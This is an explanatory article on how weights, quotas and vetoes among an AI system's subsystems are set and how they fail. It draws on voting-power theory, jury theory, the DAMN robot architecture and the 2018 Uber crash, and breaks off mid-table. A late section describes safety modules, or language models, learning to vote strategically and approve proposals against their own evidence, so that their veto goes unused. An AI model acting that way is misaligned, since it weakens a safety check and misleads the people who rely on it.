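# Veto thresholds and weighted votes among the subsystems of an AI: how they are set and how they fail

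## What weights, quotas and vetoes are

Some AI systems make decisions by combining the outputs of several parts. A delivery robot, for instance, might contain a planner that proposes a route, a cost module that estimates time and battery use, and a safety module that estimates the chance of a collision. These outputs will sometimes favor different actions, so the robot needs a rule for choosing one. Designers can give each part a numerical weight, and they can give some parts a veto, which is the power to stop an action outright. The mathematics of weights and vetoes comes from the study of legislatures, shareholder meetings and international councils, so most of its worked examples involve groups of people. It also applies to software because it depends only on the voting rule.

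Each part with a say in the decision is a *member*. The action the members vote on is a *proposal*. The *default outcome* is what happens if no proposal passes. For example, the robot might stand still or continue on its last approved route. Turna and Wormleighton (2026), in *A Toric Approach to Social Choice Theory*, call yes–no rules of this kind status quo systems, because a failed vote leaves things as they were.

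A member's *weight* is the number that multiplies its vote. Designers may derive it from the member's past accuracy or simply choose it. The *quota* is the weighted total a proposal needs to pass. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a proposal passes when the weights of the members that vote yes add up to at least the quota.

Under such a rule, a member has a *veto* if no proposal can pass without its yes. A *dictator* can pass or block any proposal by itself. A *powerless member*, which voting theorists call a dummy or null voter, has a vote that never changes the result, however the others vote.

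### The veto test

A member has a veto exactly when its weight w is greater than W − q, where W is the sum of all the weights and q is the quota. Without that member's support, a proposal can get at most W − w, which is less than q when w is greater than W − q. Otherwise, the other members can pass a proposal without it if they all vote yes.

Suppose the planner has weight 0.5, the cost module 0.3 and the safety module 0.2, with a quota of 0.6. The total weight W is 1, so W − q is 0.4, and only the planner has enough weight for a veto. If the safety module votes no and the other two vote yes, the yes votes total 0.8 and the robot takes the route.

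The planner is not a dictator here, because its weight of 0.5 falls short of the quota. If the quota were 0.5, the planner could pass one route alone while the cost and safety modules together passed another, incompatible route. To prevent this, Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, advise a quota strictly above half the total weight. Under such a quota, any member with enough weight to pass a proposal alone also has a veto, which makes it a dictator.

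### Why a light member cannot hold a veto alone

The robot's designer may well want only the safety module to have a veto, but raising the quota will not achieve this. A weight of 0.2 exceeds W − q only when the quota is above 0.8, and by then the cost module's 0.3 and the planner's 0.5 exceed it too, so the robot moves only when all three agree. With any set of weights, if one member has a veto, every heavier member has one too. Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The Golden Number and Fibonacci Sequences in the Design of Voting Structures*, state the more general fact that if adding a lighter member turns a losing group into a winning one, adding a heavier member in its place would do so too. For the safety module alone to have a veto, it needs either the largest weight in the system or a separate rule outside the sum.

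For the first option, Turna and Wormleighton give each ordinary member a weight of 1 and each veto holder a large weight M. With *a* veto holders, and *r* ordinary members whose agreement is also necessary, the quota is *a*M + *r*. In a system of *n* members, the veto test requires M to exceed *n* − *a* − *r*. For a robot whose safety module must agree along with at least one of the other two modules, M must exceed 1, so weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of 3 are enough.

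The second option keeps the old weights and adds a clause that the safety module must vote yes. For plain yes–no votes, the same rule could be written without the clause, because, as Rushdi and Rushdi note, adding vetoes to a weighted rule always produces another weighted rule with different numbers. But the clause can change the power of members it does not mention. With the original weights and the quota of 0.6, the planner and the safety module reach 0.7 and can pass a route by themselves, while the cost module and the safety module reach only 0.5. The planner therefore keeps its veto, and the cost module has no power despite holding 30% of the weight. Lowering the quota to 0.5 fixes this, because the safety module can then pass a route with either partner.

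Some rules that set separate requirements for different subsystems cannot be expressed as a weighted vote. Suppose an AI has two safety modules and three planners, and a decision passes only if at least one safety module and at least two planners agree. The two safety modules hold a veto jointly, but neither holds one alone. Rushdi and Rushdi analyse the same structure as a family parliament of two parents and three children. Safety module A can pass a decision with planners 1 and 2, and safety module B can pass one with planners 2 and 3. If these groups swap safety module A for planner 3, one has three planners and the other has two safety modules and one planner, so neither can pass anything. In a weighted vote, at least one of the new groups would still pass, because the swap leaves their combined weight unchanged at twice the quota or more.

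### Weight is not power

The best-known case of a powerless member comes from the council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Under the weighted rule in force from 1958 to 1973, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg's vote, one of 17, could change a result under this rule only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because their weights were all even.

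Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the classic way to measure this gap in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They warned that a voting structure can hide a bias in the distribution of power that its designers neither intended nor suspected. In their index, the members' weights are added one at a time in some order, and the member whose weight brings the total to or past the quota is *pivotal*. A member's share of power is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, and the shares sum to 1. In the 1958 council, the large countries each have a share of 14/60, Belgium and the Netherlands each have 9/60, and Luxembourg has zero. Had the quota been 13, Luxembourg's share would have been 7/60, the same as Belgium's.

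Applied to the robot, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 throughout, the index gives an awkward result:

| Quota | Groups that can pass a proposal | Members with a veto | Safety module's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Planner with at least one other | Planner | 1/6 |
| 0.75 | Planner and cost module, with or without safety module | Planner, cost module | 0 |
| 0.85 | All three together | All three | 1/3 |

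A designer who raises the quota from 0.6 to 0.75 to make the robot more careful instead removes all of the safety module's influence. Another small increase gives the module a veto. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) describes the general problem that shares of influence can fluctuate sharply with minute changes to the quota. Anyone who sets these numbers by intuition should recompute the shares after every adjustment.

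The veto in the United Nations Security Council can be expressed as a voting weight. Leaving out abstentions, a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. The equivalent weighted rule gives each permanent member a weight of 7 and each of the ten others a weight of 1, with a quota of 39. The total weight is 45, so W − q is 6, and only the permanent members have weights above that. Without one permanent member, the other fourteen reach only 38.

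A non-permanent member is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine non-permanent members come before it. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! ways to order the eight members that come first and 6! ways to order the six that follow. Dividing 84 × 8! × 6! by the 15! possible orders gives 4/2145, or about 0.19%. The ten non-permanent members together hold 40/2145 of the power, which leaves 421/2145, or about 19.6%, for each permanent member. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) reaches the same values by a different method. A permanent member has 7 times the weight of a non-permanent one and about 105 times the power.

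Adding members with little weight does little to dilute the power of those with a veto. Before the enlargement of 1965, the UN Security Council had six non-permanent members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution. According to *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, an article on the popular mathematics site Gonit Sora, the permanent members held 98.7% of the power before the enlargement and about 98.1% after it. Each non-permanent member had less power than before.

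These figures depend on the index. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) compares three, which put the ratio between a permanent and a non-permanent member's power at roughly 100 to 1 (Shapley–Shubik), 10 to 1 (Banzhaf) and 2.5 to 1 (Deegan–Packel). The Banzhaf index does not take order into account. It is based on the number of combinations of other members' votes in which one member's vote decides the outcome, which is 848 for a permanent member of the Council and 84 for a non-permanent one. The Deegan–Packel index is based only on winning groups with no member to spare, and splits the credit equally within each. Every such group in the Council contains all five permanent members and four of the ten others, so a permanent member belongs to 2.5 times as many of these groups as a non-permanent one. Abe observes that critics of a voting rule have an incentive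 to quote the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters have an incentive to quote the one that makes it look evenly spread. A developer describing how much say a safety module has faces the same temptation. The choice of index does not affect whether a member has a veto or has no power at all.

Power to stop proposals is also different from power to get them passed. A companion paper, *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023), defines a member's power to prevent as the chance that its vote was decisive, given that the proposal passed, and its power to initiate as the same chance, given that the proposal failed. In the Security Council, 848 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns pass a resolution, and a permanent member could have stopped every one of them. Of the 31,920 patterns that fail, only 848, or 2.7%, would pass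 if that member switched from no to yes. Similarly, a safety module with a veto can keep the robot from taking a bad route but has little means of getting a good one adopted.

All these calculations treat orders or voting patterns as equally likely. Modules that read the same sensors or learned from the same data tend to vote together, so an index describes the voting rule but poorly predicts how often each module will decide the outcome in practice.

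### Compensatory rules and hard vetoes

Modules often output a score instead of a yes or a no. A weighted sum of scores is the usual example of a *compensatory rule*, in which support from some members can offset another's objection. If each of the robot's modules scores a route from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with the original weights and the quota of 0.6, a route that gets 0.95 from the planner, 0.9 from the cost module and 0.1 from the safety module totals 0.765 and passes. It would still pass if the safety module gave it zero.

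A hard veto is non-compensatory, meaning that other advantages can't outweigh it. The safety module might block any route if it estimates the chance of a collision at more than one in ten thousand, however fast or cheap the route is. An estimated chance of one in ten thousand is then the module's *veto threshold*.

Scores also weaken the vetoes that weights create. The planner, with its weight of 0.5, can still stop a route by scoring it at zero. But if the other two modules give full marks, any planner score of 0.2 or more lets the route through, so the planner's nominal veto has no effect when its score is only moderately bad. Giving the safety module the largest weight helps it push routes through as well as block them. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for the planner and 0.2 for cost, a route with a perfect safety score passes with a total of 0.625 even if both other modules score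 it at 0.25. For graded scores, a separate veto clause is therefore cleaner, because it can only stop proposals.

Compensation takes account of how large a risk is. A slight risk of scratching a parcel should not cancel a delivery, and a weighted sum can treat it as minor. But the sum also lets enough saved minutes outweigh a serious risk to a pedestrian. A hard veto rules out that trade, but it relies heavily on one estimate and one cut-off. A route just above the risk threshold fails whatever its merits, and one just below it is not penalised unless the rule also includes the safety score in the sum. Designers can use both, with a veto for the gravest risks and weights for everything else.

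### How vetoes add up

A veto is meant to prevent *missed harm*, the passing of a harmful proposal, but each veto also adds a chance of a *false block*, the stopping of a safe one. Giving another member a veto can lower the rate of missed harm and cannot raise it, but the rate of false blocks can grow far above any single member's error rate. If six members each have a veto and each independently blocks 10% of safe proposals, a safe proposal passes all six with probability 0.9 to the sixth power, or 0.53, so the system blocks 47% of safe proposals. With three such members it blocks 27%, and with twelve it blocks 72%.

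For the six members together to block only 10% of safe proposals, each would have to block fewer than 2%. If each member instead blocked 10%, an agent that needed approval for five safe steps in a row would complete the sequence about 4% of the time, assuming that errors are independent across members and steps.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that members err independently. The joint rate would be 10% if all six members wrongly blocked the same proposals, and 60% if no two ever wrongly blocked the same one. Members that err together add few false blocks, but they may also overlook the same dangers, in which case the extra vetoes add little protection.

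A designer can also raise the *blocking number*, the number of members that must object to stop a proposal. Requiring two objections out of six, with the same independent 10% error rates, cuts false blocks from 47% to 11%. But it also lets through any harmful proposal that only one member objects to.

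## How weights and veto thresholds follow from error rates and costs

The robot's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were arbitrary. A designer who knows each member's error rate and the cost of each kind of error can calculate the weights and the quota instead. The method comes from the theory of juries and expert committees. It assumes that the members share one goal and differ only in how well they recognise the action that serves it. This assumption holds when modules all estimate whether a route is safe, but not when a planner votes for speed and a safety module votes for caution, because no single answer is correct for both.

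### Weights from accuracy

Suppose each member votes on whether a proposal is harmful or safe, and a member with accuracy p is right with probability p in either case. Suppose also that harm and safety are equally likely beforehand, that both kinds of error cost the same, and that members err independently. The rule that is right most often is then a weighted majority vote, in which each member has the weight

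w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and p/(1 − p) is the odds that the member is right, so w is the member's *log-odds*. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman give the same formula in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) and credit a proof that Shapley wrote in 1979.

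A member with 80% accuracy votes "harmful" on 80% of harmful proposals and 20% of safe ones, so its "harmful" vote multiplies the odds of harm by four. A "safe" vote from a member with 70% accuracy divides the odds by 7/3. When votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into the formula's sum of weights. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that machine-learning researchers call this rule naive Bayes. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) applies it to combining several machine classifiers.

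A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The weight is 0.85 at 70% accuracy, 2.20 at 90%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the system should count the member's vote for the opposite side.

Each weight depends only on that member's own accuracy, so a designer can add a module without recalculating the others' weights, though the addition changes how much power the others have. The weights also need not be exact, since many sets of weights produce the same winning groups. In Shapley and Grofman's example of five members with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%, the best member alone is right 90% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%. Weights of 1/3 for each of the two strong members and 1/9 for each of the others raise this to 92.7%, the highest accuracy possible. The two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the majority of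 the other three decides when they disagree.

In practice the accuracies are estimates from a test set. A module that made no mistakes on only 50 test cases has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, which would let it overrule all the others. One common correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, which makes the estimate 51/52 and the weight 3.93. There may be no single best correction. Berend and Kontorovich find that no rule based on estimates is optimal if the designer treats the accuracies as fixed but unknown numbers.

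### When one member should rule

Under these assumptions, a member should decide alone when its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. A member with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.94. Three members with 70% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.54, so the system should follow the stronger member even when all three disagree with it. Four such members have a combined weight of 3.39, so they should overrule the stronger member if they all disagree with it.

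The fourth member adds very little accuracy. With one 95% member and four 70% members, the log-odds rule is right 95.4% of the time, against 95% for the strong member alone. Giving all five equal votes would lower the figure to 90.3%. Domination, in which one member settles every outcome, is therefore sometimes the most accurate arrangement, or close to it. But this depends on the estimate of the strong member's accuracy. If its real accuracy were 90%, its weight would be 2.20 and the three 70% members should be able to outvote it.

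A small change in one member can also change the best rule for the whole group. Shapley and Grofman consider three members with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%. The best rule for them is to follow the third member. If the first member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, although the third is still the most accurate.

### When "yes" and "no" differ in reliability

A single accuracy figure is often inadequate for a safety module, which may rarely raise a false alarm but miss many real dangers, or the reverse. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived a more general optimal rule in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). *When Is Voting Optimal?* (Ben-Yashar and Danziger, 2014) sets out the version that applies here, in which a member's "yes" and "no" carry different weights.

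A module *flags* a proposal when it votes that the proposal is harmful. If it flags a fraction h of harmful proposals and a fraction s of safe ones, a flag multiplies the odds that the proposal is harmful by h/s, and an approval multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − s). The weights of the two votes are the logarithms of these factors. They are equal in size only when the module is equally accurate on harmful and safe proposals.

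A detector's flag and its approval can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. A detector that flags 10% of harmful proposals and 0.01% of safe ones misses 90% of the harmful ones, but its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 1,000. Its approval multiplies them by 0.9, which is almost no evidence of safety. If a second detector flags 99.9% of harmful proposals and half of all safe ones, its flag only doubles the odds, while its approval divides them by 500. The first detector is a much better candidate for a veto, even though it misses far more harm. The second is more useful for clearing proposals.

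### The cost of each error

So far, we have assumed that both errors are equally bad and that harm is as likely as safety. Neither assumption is realistic for a safety decision. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, drop both and show that the members' weights stay the same. The optimal rule adds two constants to the weighted sum, one for how likely each answer is beforehand and one for what is at stake in each case, and these constants in effect set the quota.

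The blocking rule follows from comparing expected costs. Let P be the probability that a proposal is harmful after all the votes are in. Let M be the cost of a missed harm and F the cost of a false block, each measured against what the correct decision would have brought. Passing the proposal has an expected cost of P × M. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. The system should therefore block when

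P / (1 − P) > F / M.

The system should block when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false block divided by the cost of a missed harm. If a missed harm costs 1,000 times as much as a false block, the system should block at odds above 0.001, or a probability of about 0.1%. If it costs 10 times as much, the odds must exceed 0.1, a probability of about 9.1%. The robot's veto threshold of one in ten thousand implies that a collision costs about 10,000 times as much as an unnecessary refusal.

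F depends on the default outcome. Standing still on a wide pavement may delay the robot by a few minutes, but standing still on a level crossing could be worse than taking most of the possible routes. M also varies, because a collision with a pedestrian is much worse than a collision with a kerb. A fixed threshold is exactly right for only one ratio of F to M.

For members of equal accuracy, the same calculation gives the number of objections needed to block a proposal. Suppose five modules are each 90% accurate, and one proposal in a hundred is harmful. If a missed harm is 10 times as bad as a false block, at least four modules must object to justify blocking. If it is 1,000 times as bad, two are enough. A single objection justifies blocking over four approvals only if a missed harm is more than about 72,000 times as bad as a false block. Giving each of five equally good modules its own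 veto is thus hard to justify unless the potential harm is very serious or the modules look for different dangers. If they look for different dangers, four approvals are little evidence about whether the fifth module's objection is right.

Nitzan and Paroush show that a decision-maker should act without consulting anyone when the prior odds and the stakes together outweigh every possible combination of votes. A system that would block every proposal no matter what its modules reported is in this position, and fixing it requires better modules rather than different weights.

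### A flag that gains and loses its veto

In an invented example, a system has one safety module and two task modules, and one proposal in a hundred is harmful, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 99. The safety module flags 95% of harmful proposals and 5% of safe ones. Each task module flags 60% of harmful proposals and 20% of safe ones. The modules err independently.

A flag from the safety module multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95/0.05, or 19. This is strong evidence, but harm is rare. Of 10,000 proposals, 100 are harmful, and the module flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct.

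An approval from a task module multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.8, or one half. If the safety module flags a proposal and both task modules approve it, the odds of harm are

(1/99) × 19 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.048.

This corresponds to a probability of about 4.6%. Whether the system should block depends on the costs:

| Safety module | Task modules | Odds of harm | Missed harm costs 1,000 times a false block | Missed harm costs 10 times a false block |
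|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Both approve | 0.048 | Block | Pass |
| Flags | One flags | 0.29 | Block | Block |
| Flags | Both flag | 1.7 | Block | Block |
| Approves | Both approve | 0.00013 | Pass | Pass |
| Approves | One flags | 0.00080 | Pass | Pass |
| Approves | Both flag | 0.0048 | Block | Pass |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the safety module's flag always stops the proposal, so the module has a veto even without a separate clause granting one. At 10, the two task modules can outvote it. The module loses its veto when the ratio falls below about 21, which is 1 divided by 0.048. The modules and their weights are the same at both ratios, but the change in costs moves the quota, which changes the result of the veto test from the previous section.

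Per 10,000 proposals, the stricter rule, set for the higher ratio, misses about 3 harmful proposals and blocks 871 safe ones. The looser rule, set for the lower ratio, misses about 20 and blocks 178. If a false block counts as one unit of loss and a missed harm as 1,000, the total loss is about 4,100 units under the stricter rule and about 20,400 under the looser one. If a missed harm counts as 10 units, the totals are about 900 and 380.

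Even at a ratio of 1,000, the veto disappears if enough task modules join the system, because each approval halves the odds. With seven approvals against the safety module's flag, the odds are 0.0015 and the system should still block the proposal. With eight, the odds are 0.00075 and the proposal passes. A developer who adds task modules for unrelated reasons could remove the safety module's veto without noticing, because its weight stays the same.

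The eight approvals justify this only if the task modules err independently. If all eight were copies of one model that made identical errors, their approvals would provide only as much evidence as one approval, and the odds of harm would be 0.096, nearly a hundred times the level at which the system should block.

The safety module's false-alarm rate mainly affects how much its flags should count, while its miss rate mainly affects how much its approvals should count. If the module really flagged 80% of harmful proposals instead of 95%, a flag would still multiply the odds of harm by 16, but an approval would leave those odds four times as high as the designer had calculated. If one task module flagged a proposal and the safety module approved it, the odds of harm would be 0.0032 instead of 0.00080. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the system should block that proposal but would pass it. To measure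 the miss rate, a developer needs many examples of harmful proposals, which are usually the hardest cases to collect.

### From a flag to a risk score

Many modules can report a probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no vote. Ben-Yashar and Danziger argue that votes waste this information, because a voter must cast the same vote whether it is 51% or 99% sure. They prove that a weighted vote with a suitable quota can match the best possible rule in general only if each voter's estimate takes at most two values, or three if voters can abstain. A continuous score can take many more values, so reducing it to a yes or a no loses information.

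Suppose one module's evidence either doubles or halves the odds of harm, while a second module's evidence multiplies them by four, leaves them unchanged or divides them by four. Harm and safety are equally likely beforehand, and both errors are equally bad. When the second module has no evidence either way, the first should decide. But if the second can only vote yes or no, it must use one of those votes for its neutral cases too, and no choice of weights can separate those cases from the strong ones that get the same vote.

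Each module's score already includes the prior odds, so multiplying the modules' odds together counts the prior several times. If three modules have no evidence beyond the fact that 1% of proposals are harmful, each reports 1%. Multiplying their odds gives about one in a million, when the combined estimate should still be 1%. Ben-Yashar and Danziger's rule divides each module's odds by the prior odds, multiplies the results, and then multiplies by the prior odds once.

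A veto threshold on the safety module's own score follows from the same rule. Let r be the module's estimated probability of harm, and let L be the factor by which the other members' votes multiply the odds. The system should block when

r / (1 − r) > (F / M) / L.

If the other members have no evidence, L is 1 and the costs alone set the threshold. In the invented example, two approving task modules make L equal to one quarter. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the safety module's odds must then exceed 0.004 to block, a score of about 0.4%. At a ratio of 10, they must exceed 0.4, a score of about 29%. The module's flag corresponds to a score of 16%, so it blocks at a ratio of 1,000 but not at 10.

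The designer should set the threshold for a hard veto using the value of L most favourable to the proposal, so that above it no combination of the other subsystems' votes could justify passing the proposal. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 0.4%. Scores between roughly 0.01% and 0.4% belong in the weighted sum, because the task modules' votes can still decide the outcome. Below that range, the proposal should pass even if both task modules flag it.

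All of this requires *calibrated* scores, meaning that about 1% of the proposals the module scores at 1% turn out to be harmful. A module that scores proposals at 0.1% when the real rate is 1% will pass some that the designer meant it to block. The weights cannot correct this error, but the designer can correct it by checking the scores against outcomes and rescaling them.

### Members that vote strategically

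The calculations above assume that each member votes according to its own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) study jurors who instead choose the vote that gives the best expected verdict under the jury's voting rule. They find that requiring unanimity to convict can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that wrongful convictions may become more common as the jury grows.

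If conviction requires unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who leans towards innocence can therefore reason that their vote matters only if everyone else has seen signs of guilt. That combined evidence may outweigh the juror's own, so the juror votes to convict. When every juror reasons this way, a unanimous verdict contains much less information than it seems to.

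In an AI system where every member has a veto, passing a proposal corresponds to a jury's conviction, since both require unanimity, and blocking it corresponds to acquittal. A wrongful conviction is then a missed harm, where the system passes a harmful proposal, and a wrongful acquittal is a false block, where it stops a harmless one. This can be confusing because a guilty verdict sounds like a finding of danger rather than approval.

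Take members with 70% accuracy, with harm and safety equally likely and both errors equally costly. A member of a group of three sees evidence of harm. If the other two vote honestly and both approve, the odds that the proposal is safe are (7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7), or 7 to 3. The member does better to approve. Once the others reason the same way, however, their approvals become weaker evidence, and the members settle into approving against their own evidence some of the time. Solving the model for its equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing its behaviour, gives a rate of 31% for three members and 65% for six:

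| Members, each with a veto | Voting | Missed harm, as share of harmful proposals | False blocks, as share of safe proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest | 2.7% | 66% |
| 3 | Strategic | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | Honest | 0.07% | 88% |
| 6 | Strategic | 19% | 49% |

Doubling the number of vetoes almost eliminates missed harm when members are honest, but it also blocks most safe proposals. The same change makes missed harm slightly more common if members are strategic. The earlier result that an extra veto can never increase missed harm holds only if the other members keep voting as before.

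Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on human subjects in groups of three and six. Some groups needed a majority to "convict", and others needed unanimity. The researchers also varied whether subjects could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to "convict" even when their private information pointed to "innocence", roughly as the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later study with larger juries, reports that strategic voting occurs, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts.

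The theoretical case against unanimity also depends on details of the procedure. Many real juries discuss the evidence before they vote, and a split vote can lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity performs better than any other voting rule. In software, the closest equivalents would be letting modules exchange evidence before they vote and sending a disputed proposal back for revision and another vote.

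Whether software votes strategically depends mostly on how its developers built and trained it. Strategic voting in the jury model needs no ulterior motive, because jurors vote against their own evidence out of a shared wish for the correct verdict. So software could vote strategically even if, as Eaves (2018) claims in *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing*, programs left to themselves behave predictably and "cannot possess ulterior motives". Eaves's examples come from Windows NT networks and internet name servers.

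A collision detector that is trained on labelled examples and flags anything above a fixed score does not vote strategically, because its output is the same whether it holds a veto or only advises. The honest rows of the table describe such a system if the members' errors are independent. A language model could vote strategically, reasoning much as a juror does, if its instructions describe the voting rule and tell it to aim for the best joint outcome. Experiments on human subjects cannot establish how often it would.

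Training can have the same effect without any explicit reasoning. Suppose every member has a veto, and developers train a safety module on the results of the whole system's decisions. When another member blocks a proposal, the safety module's vote doesn't change the result, so the module learns only from proposals that everyone else approved, which are mostly safe. It may learn to approve proposals that it would have flagged if it had been trained separately.

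This is not always a fault. In the invented example, suppose the safety module holds a formal veto and receives both task modules' approvals as input. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the odds of harm are 0.048, far above the threshold of 0.001, so the module should still block, and strategic and honest voting agree. At a ratio of 10, the threshold rises to 0.1, so the module should let the proposal through despite its own flag, avoiding a veto that the costs don't justify. The danger is training with the wrong costs. If a missed harm really costs 1,000 times as much as a false block but the training reward sets the ratio at 10, the module would learn never to use its veto against two approvals.

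Developers can avoid much of the problem by training and testing the safety module on its own, against labelled outcomes, and applying the costs of errors only in the combining rule. Ben-Yashar and Danziger show that when members share a goal and the system combines their probabilities optimally, reporting those probabilities truthfully is an equilibrium. A member then doesn't need to adjust its report for the other members' information, because the combining rule already accounts for it.

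## Robot steering by vote and the braking delay in the 2018 Uber crash

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University were steering robots by weighted vote in the 1990s. Their Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN) ran on experimental vehicles that followed roads and crossed open country. Its members, which Rosenblatt (1997) calls behaviours in *DAMN*, each had one job, such as following the road, avoiding obstacles or heading for a goal. A central program called the arbiter combined their votes into a command. The design is now mainly of historical interest, but its voting rule is simple enough to check by hand.

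### How the behaviours voted

Each behaviour gave every steering command, from hard left to hard right, a vote between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for). The arbiter multiplied each vote by the behaviour's weight, added up the results for each command and chose the command with the highest total. It also smoothed the totals across neighbouring commands, so that the steering didn't jump between a few fixed angles.

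*A Reactive System for Open Terrain Navigation* (Langer, Rosenblatt and Hebert, 1994) describes how the obstacle-avoidance behaviour voted on 39 possible arcs. It gave −1 to an arc on which the vehicle would hit something within a set minimum distance, and +1 to an arc with no collision within a set maximum distance. For collisions between those distances, it gave a negative vote that weakened with distance. Arcs that narrowly missed an obstacle also lost some of their score. The maximum distance kept obstacles far ahead from blocking the vehicle before they posed any threat.

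The vehicle's users chose the weights, and the arbiter scaled them to add up to 1. A separate module, the mode manager, could change the weights during a mission or switch a behaviour off by setting its weight to zero.

In the following example, the votes are invented, but the weights of 0.75 for obstacle avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking are ones the engineers used:

| Turn | Obstacle avoidance | Goal seeking | Weighted total |
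|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Soft left | +1 | +0.6 | 0.90 |
| Straight ahead | +0.2 | +1 | 0.40 |
| Soft right | −1 | −0.6 | −0.90 |
| Hard right | +0.2 | −1 | −0.10 |

The vehicle turns softly to the left, although going straight would suit the goal better.

Some earlier robots instead gave their behaviours fixed priorities and obeyed only the highest-priority one that issued a command. If obstacle avoidance has priority and finds two turns equally safe, such a system can't use the goal to choose between them. Rosenblatt wanted several goals to affect each decision at once.

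Averaging the behaviours' preferred commands also takes them all into account, but it can produce a command that none of them supports. If one behaviour steers left around a tree and another steers right, the average may point straight at the tree. Rosenblatt notes that voting removes the need to average. Obstacle avoidance can vote against going straight while leaving both ways around the tree open.

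Rosenblatt's doctoral thesis, also titled *DAMN* (1997), adds a variant in which behaviours rate possible states of the world instead of commands. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*, the arbiter keeps a local map of these ratings and uses it to evaluate each possible action.

### A heavy vote or a veto?

Obstacle avoidance had no true veto over steering, but a large enough weight could give it something close to one. Suppose its weight is w and the other behaviours share the remaining 1 − w. If it votes −1 on a dangerous turn and all the others vote +1, the total is 1 − 2w. If it votes +1 on a clear turn and all the others vote −1, the total is 2w − 1, so the clear turn always wins if w is more than one half. With a weight of 0.75, the totals are −0.5 for the dangerous turn and +0.5 for the clear one.

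This protection can fail when no turn is clear. Suppose going straight would cause an immediate collision, so obstacle avoidance votes −1, while goal seeking votes +1. Turning left would cause a collision further off, so obstacle avoidance votes −0.4, but goal seeking votes −1. If obstacle avoidance has a weight of 0.75 and goal seeking has a weight of 0.25, going straight gets −0.50 and turning left gets −0.55, so the vehicle goes straight, which is more dangerous. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the totals are −0.80 and −0.46, so it turns left.

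If obstacle avoidance votes −1 on every turn, the other behaviours' votes determine the turn. The steering arbiter had no minimum total and no default outcome such as stopping, so it always chose the turn with the highest total, however low.

DAMN treated speed differently. Each speed behaviour set a maximum speed, and the arbiter used the lowest of these. Every speed behaviour therefore had a real veto over any speed above its limit. One of them kept the vehicle from tipping over or skidding on a turn, and no amount of support for going faster could override that limit.

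With weights of either 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.9 and 0.1, the vehicles reached their goals while avoiding obstacles, and the developers concluded that the exact weights mattered little. But both pairs give obstacle avoidance more than half of the total, so these tests can't show what happens when it has less than half. Langer and colleagues also report an encouraging result from a single run, in which a vehicle completed a one-kilometre loop over rough ground at an average of 2 metres per second without anyone intervening.

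The engineers set their obstacle detector to be cautious, so it sometimes reported obstacles that weren't there. The vehicle added each new obstacle to its map immediately and removed it if the next overlapping images didn't confirm it. At 2 metres per second, the system could usually delete a false obstacle before the vehicle had turned much to avoid it. Two decades later, Uber's engineers faced the same problem of false alarms at about ten times the speed, and chose to delay the car's emergency response while the system checked the hazard.

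### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

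| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system interpreted Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
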